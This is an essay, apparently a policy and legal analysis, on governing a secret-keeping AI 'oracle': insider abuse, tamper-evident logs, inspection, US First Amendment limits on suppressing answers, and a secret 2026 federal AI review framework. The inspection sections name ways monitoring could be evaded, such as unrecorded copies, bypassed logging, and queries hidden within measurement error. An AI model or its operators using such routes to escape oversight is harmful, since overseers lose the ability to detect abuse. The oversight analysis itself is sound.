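Knowing how the atomic bomb worked gave a physicist at Los Alamos little personal power, because he would have needed a government's factories to build one. But the 20 people in an oracle's core group could use many of its answers themselves. They could ask which companies were about to fail, how to win a particular election or which argument would persuade a particular judge. A grader looking for weapons and software attacks might pass all of these answers as harmless, because the danger would come from only 20 people having them.

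Members of the core group would also influence what everyone else could know. If they set the grading rules, they could restrict answers that embarrassed them or helped their competitors, and say the reason was too dangerous to explain. American officials used nuclear secrecy this way to hide experiments on human beings.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which only one state has superintelligence. They think that state might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, and that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government unshakable. Rivals who feared this might attack first. Barnett and Scher compare several ways governments could handle advanced AI. They rate a national project, in which the US government races ahead and takes control, as low in the risk of misuse but high in the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. The two ratings are connected, because keeping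 dangerous abilities from terrorists also leaves those abilities with a small group that nobody else can match. Both works consider AI that can act in the world. An oracle's owners would need people to carry out its plans, and some of those people might refuse. This would make it harder for the owners to seize power, though the oracle could advise them on whom to recruit.

Rivals limit this power for the same reason they limit secrecy. The core group in the worked example might have an answer to itself for centuries if it had no rivals, but for about 17 months if *r* were 0.5. People who worry mainly about terrorists will want a low *r*, while those who worry mainly about the core group have some reason to want a higher one.

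The design can make it harder for insiders to abuse the oracle. The core group should have to name a project for each question, like everyone else, and nobody should grade the answers to their own questions. The owner could also require two people to approve each of the core group's questions, much as American forces don't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. If each of the 20 members has a 5% chance of being willing to abuse the oracle, the chance that at least one is willing is about 64%, but the chance that two members picked at random are both willing is only 0.25%.

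This protection depends on the system choosing the second person, because a dishonest member would pick a friend. Even when the system chooses, he might keep trying until it pairs him with another dishonest member, so an honest partner has to report a bad question as well as refuse it.

### Inspectors from outside

Such rules won't help if the whole core group, or whoever controls its computers, decides to ignore them, so somebody outside has to be able to find out. Governments already have experts who examine unreleased or restricted models. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI gave the American and British government AI institutes access to an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. In May 2026 the American institute agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to The Guardian's *US and Tech Firms Strike Deal to Review AI Models* (2026). These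 experts examine what a model can do, but inspectors of an oracle's core group would have to examine how people had used it.

Inspectors would need a log that the owner couldn't edit undetected. Each entry could carry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Inspectors would copy the latest code every day. If someone later changed or deleted an old entry, the codes after it would no longer match the inspectors' copy. They could check this without reading any of the questions.

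But to find abuse, inspectors would have to read some of the questions. If each of the 20 members asked two questions per working day, the group would ask about 10,000 a year. If ten of those were abusive, inspectors who read 300 at random would have only a 26% chance of seeing any of them. Four inspectors could read all 10,000 if each read ten per working day, so they wouldn't need to rely on a sample.

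Inspectors can leak too. Adding four inspectors to a group of 20 people cuts the median lifetime of a secret from 347 years to 289 if there are no rivals, but shortens it by less than a day if *r* is 0.5. An owner would therefore have a very weak case for refusing inspection to protect its secrets whenever rivals were close behind.

Questions asked outside the log are a much harder problem. The owner might have an unrecorded copy of the oracle, or an engineer might bypass the logging system. Inspectors could compare the log with the use of electricity and chips, much as nuclear inspectors measure uranium. This might expose large-scale secret use, but a few questions would fall within the measurement error. If the oracle answered a million questions a day and the measurements were accurate to 1%, someone could hide 10,000 questions a day, and a handful might be enough to plan a coup. Engineers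 might build chips that run the oracle's weights only through the logging system, but the owner's staff would have the skill and opportunity to defeat them.

Inspectors also need protection from the people they inspect. The Atomic Energy Commission removed Oppenheimer's clearance after he gave unwelcome advice, and a core group could do the same to an inspector who asked awkward questions. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule preventing the oracle's owner and the government department that uses it from dismissing inspectors or cutting off their access. The inspectors could publish counts of questions, refusals and overdue reviews without revealing any answers, and hear appeals from users who thought a grade was protecting somebody's reputation.

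If a government controlled the core group, its own inspectors might not be independent enough. Foreign inspectors would be, but the government is unlikely to let them read its questions about its defences. It could still let them keep the daily codes and read the electricity meters. They would then know whether somebody had altered the log, though not what was in it.

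## Would such secrecy survive in American courts?

A private company that owns an oracle may refuse to answer any question, because the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", restricts only governments. A First Amendment question arises when officials order the company to withhold an answer or forbid a user to repeat one. No court has ruled on anything like an oracle, so any prediction must rest on cases about magazines, films, encryption programs and, recently, chatbots.

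### Whose speech is an answer?

The government would probably argue that speech needs a speaker who means something by it, and that an oracle's output has none, because the oracle isn't a person and its owner doesn't know what it will say. A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, gave this argument some support in May 2025. A mother had sued Character Technologies after her teenage son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that they were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court considered either point.

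Also in May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over an accusation of embezzlement that ChatGPT had invented against a radio host, Mark Walters. The court relied partly on the constitutional limits on defamation suits that protect newspapers. Both rulings came from trial courts and do not bind other judges.

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect a model's text as its user's speech, but not to give the model itself rights. The Supreme Court has protected political spending by companies because companies are associations of people, but a model is not. Mark and Scher concede that users may have less control over the text as models improve, but they doubt courts would withdraw protection for that reason.

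The argument is probably right about somebody who asks a chatbot to polish a speech. It is weaker for an oracle, because a person who asks how to cure a disease has no answer of his own to express.

The user has a better claim as a listener. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The American readers had constitutional rights even if the foreign senders had none. The case weakens the argument for tiered access, because a government that made people register before reading certain answers would be doing much the same thing. The government could reply that the postal law concerned opinions and embarrassed people who asked for them, whereas a tier would concern working instructions for doing harm.

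A listener's right still depends on there being speech to hear. Mark and Scher compare the problem to a falling tree, whose crash doesn't become speech just because somebody hears it. But an oracle's answer contains information in words. In 2011 the Supreme Court treated even pharmacies' sales records as speech when it struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of those records. And a user who repeats an answer to a friend is plainly speaking for himself. Even if the oracle's words had no protection, the government would need a separate justification for silencing everyone who had learned them.

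### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Some of an oracle's most dangerous answers would be programs. In the 1990s, American export rules treated encryption programs as munitions, and two academics sued for the right to publish them.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Officials told him he needed a licence to publish it where foreigners could read it, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. The judges held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. They found that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no deadline for cases referred to the president and allowed no review by a court. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling.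 The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the court never decided the appeal.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing a program but required a licence for the same program in electronic form. In April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though judges must also consider what the code can do when run. It sent the case back to the trial court because the export rules had changed.

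Mark and Scher use these cases to argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the model's weights, which nobody reads. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The Bernstein judges said they had no opinion on protecting object code, because Snuffle didn't involve any, though Mark and Scher believe the court refused to protect it. The comparison is still sensible, but it supports controlling weights less strongly than they suggest.

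Later courts have often allowed limits on software because of what it does. In 2001 an appeals court in New York upheld an order barring a hackers' magazine from posting a program to unlock copy-protected DVDs. In 2008 a trial judge in Arizona rejected the "code is speech" defence of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. In a 2000 case, New York appeals judges did not treat a program's buy and sell signals as protected speech, because the seller had told customers to follow them mechanically.

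These rulings suggest that the government could control a ready-made attack program more easily than an essay explaining the flaw behind it. But the gap in danger between them is shrinking, as GLM 5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox showed. If AI can turn an explanation into a program this cheaply, a law that covers only programs will stop very little, and extending it to explanations will make it much harder to defend.

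### Could officials hold every answer until they had reviewed it?

The First Amendment doesn't apply if the oracle's owner chooses to hold back answers for grading, but a statute requiring officials to approve each answer would be a prior restraint. The government's best argument is that the statute would create a licensing system, which courts sometimes accept, rather than a ban like the one on *The Progressive*.

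*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, sets the usual conditions for licensing speech. *Governing AI R&D* lists them as clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The Bernstein judges found that the encryption rules failed several of these conditions.

The government would find the conditions very hard to meet with an oracle. If the oracle gave a million answers a day and an official spent one minute on each, the review would take about 2,100 officials working eight-hour days. Film censors had to approve a film promptly or go to court. Under the same rule, if officials refused only 100 answers a day, the government would have to bring 36,500 cases a year, roughly a tenth of the civil cases that federal trial courts now receive. A program could do most of the reviewing in seconds, but the government would still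 have to defend its refusals in court. If an answer was too advanced for any human expert to follow, only the oracle might be able to explain to the court why it was dangerous.

Licensing is easier to defend if it doesn't depend on what the speech is about. A city can require permits for large gatherings in its parks without meeting all of the conditions that apply to film censors. Mark and Scher suggest that safety tests could count as neutral because they target dangerous conduct by a model, such as deception or seeking power. That argument might work for a test of how securely a company stores its weights, but not for a rule that blocks answers about germs and allows answers about gardening. Mark and Scher expect filters against biological weapons to depend on content. The government must then show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more than it needs to.

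The government would have a strong case that it has a compelling interest in such secrecy. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train two foreign terrorist groups in peaceful ways of settling disputes. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack. Mark and Scher think an unlicensed open release of a dangerous model would raise similar concerns, since terrorists could use it too. But the law in *Holder* covered only people working with listed groups or under their direction, and the Court stressed that anyone could still speak independently. A rule that held back answers from the whole public would restrict far more people, nearly all of them harmless.

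Classifying AI research would face a stricter test. Mark and Scher regard it as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In September 2025, they thought officials lacked hard evidence of such harm from AI. An oracle's answer might provide that evidence if it contained a working attack, which the government could show a judge in a closed courtroom. This would support an order against releasing that answer, but not an order covering thousands of other answers that nobody had read.

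Courts have seldom had to rule on such secrecy. According to the paper, a trial over leaked secrets can reveal more secrets, so officials often deal with leaks quietly by dismissing the people responsible or revoking their clearances.

### People who signed an agreement

In 1977, Frank Snepp, who had been a CIA officer in Saigon, published a book criticizing the American evacuation. When he joined the agency, he had signed a promise to submit his writings for approval, but he did not submit the book. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ruled against him, six to three, without hearing oral argument. He had to hand over his earnings from the book and submit future writings about the agency for approval.

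In the H-bomb case, a magazine was eventually free to print an article full of alleged nuclear secrets, while Snepp, a former official, lost his royalties for a book that contained no secrets. The difference is mainly consent. Snepp had accepted a position of trust and its conditions, while Morland had promised the government nothing.

A government could use the same reasoning for tiered access. Specialists would sign an agreement before receiving restricted answers and would have to submit related writings for review. Anyone who objected to the terms could decline access and remain as free to speak as before. A born-secret rule gives outsiders no such choice, and they may not even know that it covers their ideas.

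The law on such agreements looks fairly settled for officials. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the review system from five former government employees, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case. The law is less settled for customers, because Snepp was an intelligence officer, not an electrical engineer at a private company. *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) may be a closer precedent. A court had ordered a religious group to give its donor records to a newspaper it was suing, and the Supreme Court let the judge forbid the newspaper to print them. The newspaper had the information only because of the court's order, and it could still publish the same facts if it learned them elsewhere. Courts would probably also accept an order limited in this way to what the oracle had told a user.

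Critics could reply that the consent isn't free. If every competent engineer needs the oracle to keep her job, declining the agreement means leaving the profession. The Supreme Court has sometimes struck down conditions that make people give up their rights in return for a benefit, and broad terms would invite a challenge on those grounds. An agreement that covered only restricted answers, and each answer only until it became public, would be much safer in court than one that covered everything she ever wrote about the power grid.

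Agreements also bind only the people who sign them, so they don't cover someone who works out an answer alone. If a specialist who signed one leaks an answer to a newspaper, the government can punish her, but to stop the newspaper from publishing it, the government has to meet the same tests as in the Pentagon Papers case.

### How can anyone obey a rule whose limits are secret?

The Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. It is hard to write a ban on dangerous knowledge that meets this requirement, because readers could learn what to look for from a precise list of what is forbidden. The nuclear classification guides are partly secret for this reason.

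The government's best authority is *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Gorin, a Soviet citizen who had bought naval intelligence reports, argued that the Espionage Act's phrase "relating to the national defense" was too vague to obey. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Act punished only people who acted in bad faith, with intent or reason to believe the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Atomic Energy Act's main offences use similar wording, so somebody who doesn't know that his essay contains Restricted Data has a good defence to a criminal charge.

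But the rule on intent doesn't help people who want to avoid trouble. A judge can issue an injunction against an honest author, as Warren did. The author can ask officials whether he may publish, but that amounts to applying for a licence. If he doesn't ask, he may drop a harmless subject to be safe. A company would probably avoid harmless subjects on a much larger scale, as Anthropic did when it first released Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked.

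An oracle's owner could obey the rule without any of its staff reading the secret guide, by giving the guide to the oracle and telling it to withhold whatever the guide covers. But the oracle would then hold a list of the state's secrets, and anyone who tricked it or stole the list would get them all. A user who was refused an answer would still not know which rule was responsible, and would need at least a lawyer with a security clearance to contest it.

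A legislature could reduce the vagueness by publishing the harmful purposes it wanted to prevent, such as causing an epidemic, and keeping only the technical thresholds secret. It could also make people liable only after an official had warned them in writing, though the warning would confirm what they had found.

### Must the government pay for what it suppresses?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the government data on its pesticides, some of it under a legal promise of confidentiality, and the Court held that breaking this promise could be a taking. An oracle's owner could cite the case to argue that the government should also pay when it forbids the owner to sell a secret.

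The government would answer that it need not pay people to stop doing harm. In 1887 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a Kansas brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. By the same reasoning, the owner of a recipe for a deadly germ has lost nothing that the law should protect. This argument is persuasive for an answer that has only harmful uses. It is weaker for an answer with a large lawful market, such as a cheaper way to enrich uranium for power stations, and weakest when the government uses the answer itself. If the NSA suppressed a way to break a cipher and then used it to read foreign messages, its action would be closer to taking property without paying for it than to banning a harmful product, as Kansas did.

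Congress has paid for secret discoveries before. The Atomic Energy Act bars patents on inventions useful only in nuclear weapons but lets inventors apply for an award, and the law on secret patents allows claims for damage. Both schemes deal with individual inventions. If an oracle produced 1,000 restricted answers a day and the government paid $10,000 for each, it would spend $3.65 billion a year, about a fifth of the last published cost of the whole classification system.

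If the government paid for every suppressed answer, owners would have a reason to ask the oracle for dangerous ones. Paying only for lost lawful sales would remove most of this incentive. But without any payment, owners would have a reason to hide discoveries from officials, as inventors can do now by not applying for patents.

### The framework nobody may read

The United States already has a partly secret system for reviewing AI models before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers submit their models for up to 30 days of classified testing before giving them to other trusted partners, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software flaws.

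By its own terms, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order is public, but officials announced in August that the framework that puts it into effect was complete and would stay unpublished, although it was not itself classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The tests are classified, as are the thresholds that determine which models the framework covers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

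On 4 August officials discussed the framework with more than ten companies at the White House. According to a Chinese news report (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*), only those companies would learn the details, and downloadable models were exempt for now. Five Democratic senators had written to ask what standards the government was using. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that only big companies have read the rules.

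The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. As Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains, it also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. So far it has obtained very little:

- By mid-September the government had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely blacked out, apart from details such as the names of two officials involved.
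- On 30 October the government withheld all 30 of the records it had found in response to a narrower request, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the October refusal. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies to properly classified information. But officials had called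 it unclassified in August. No court appears to have ruled on these grounds. If Protect Democracy wins, the public may get to read the framework, but the lawsuit does not ask the court to end the reviews.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. He cites the export controls placed on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released broadly only after officials approved in July. Conner worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he wants Congress to provide that power along with disclosure and court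 review.

The government's best legal defence is that the framework is voluntary, since a company that agrees to wait has not been restrained. But the Supreme Court looks at what officials do as well as what they call it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), it ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In 2024 it unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf. If a court found that the export controls had served as a threat, and that releasing a model was a form of speech, the framework would be at serious risk of being struck down. Outsiders cannot check its standards, and it has no known appeal procedure.

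An affected company would be best placed to bring that case, but it has good reasons not to. It needs the government's goodwill, and the delay so far has lasted weeks. Customers who had to wait could try to sue, but they would have to prove that officials, and not the company's own caution, had caused the delay.

The administration has since added a separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed in September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. On 3 December the White House published its first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors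 have no deadline for finishing. Neither the agreement nor the deadlines make the June framework public.

### Which designs would probably survive?

The table ranks ways of controlling an oracle's answers from most to least likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The ranking is a prediction based on the cases above, and a new Supreme Court decision on AI could change the order.

| Design | Main reason for its place |
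|---|---|
| 1. The owner sets its own tiers, without official pressure | The First Amendment doesn't limit private companies |
| 2. Users sign secrecy agreements that the government can enforce | *Snepp* supports this for officials, and consent strengthens the case for others |
| 3. A law punishes people who pass on weapon instructions with intent to cause harm | It restricts few innocent people and stops no publication in advance |
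| 4. Congress requires a licence to release a model, with public standards, deadlines and appeals | It could meet the *Freedman* conditions, though some tests would depend on content |
| 5. A judge forbids publication of one particular answer | The government would need strong proof of immediate harm |
| 6. Every answer in a list of fields is born secret, for everyone | It binds strangers who agreed to nothing, and its limits may be secret |
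| 7. Officials must approve every answer on any subject | It delays a huge amount of harmless speech |

The first design is the safest in court but gives the government no control. If officials threaten an owner who refuses to adopt it, they lose the legal advantage of calling it private. The fourth design would be among the least safe in court if its standards were as secret as the June framework's. It also needs a new statute, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim such a large power without clear permission from Congress.

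The sixth design might do better in court if it covered only nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act is still in force, the one judge to rule on its born-secret provision upheld it, and the government has decades of evidence about the danger. A law covering biology, software and mathematics would have none of these advantages and would restrict work that millions of people do for a living.

American law does not bind a laboratory in China, whichever design Congress chooses. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese rivals develop and sell their own. Congress could try to keep foreign models out of the United States. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, because of the data the app could collect on Americans. But a similar ban on a downloadable model would be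 very hard to enforce, and people abroad would still have the model.

Foreign models also weaken the government's case in American courts. A judge deciding whether a restriction will prevent serious harm will want to know if the same answer is available elsewhere. If a free Chinese model gives it to anyone who asks, the restriction silences Americans without keeping the secret, and officials will struggle to show that it is necessary.
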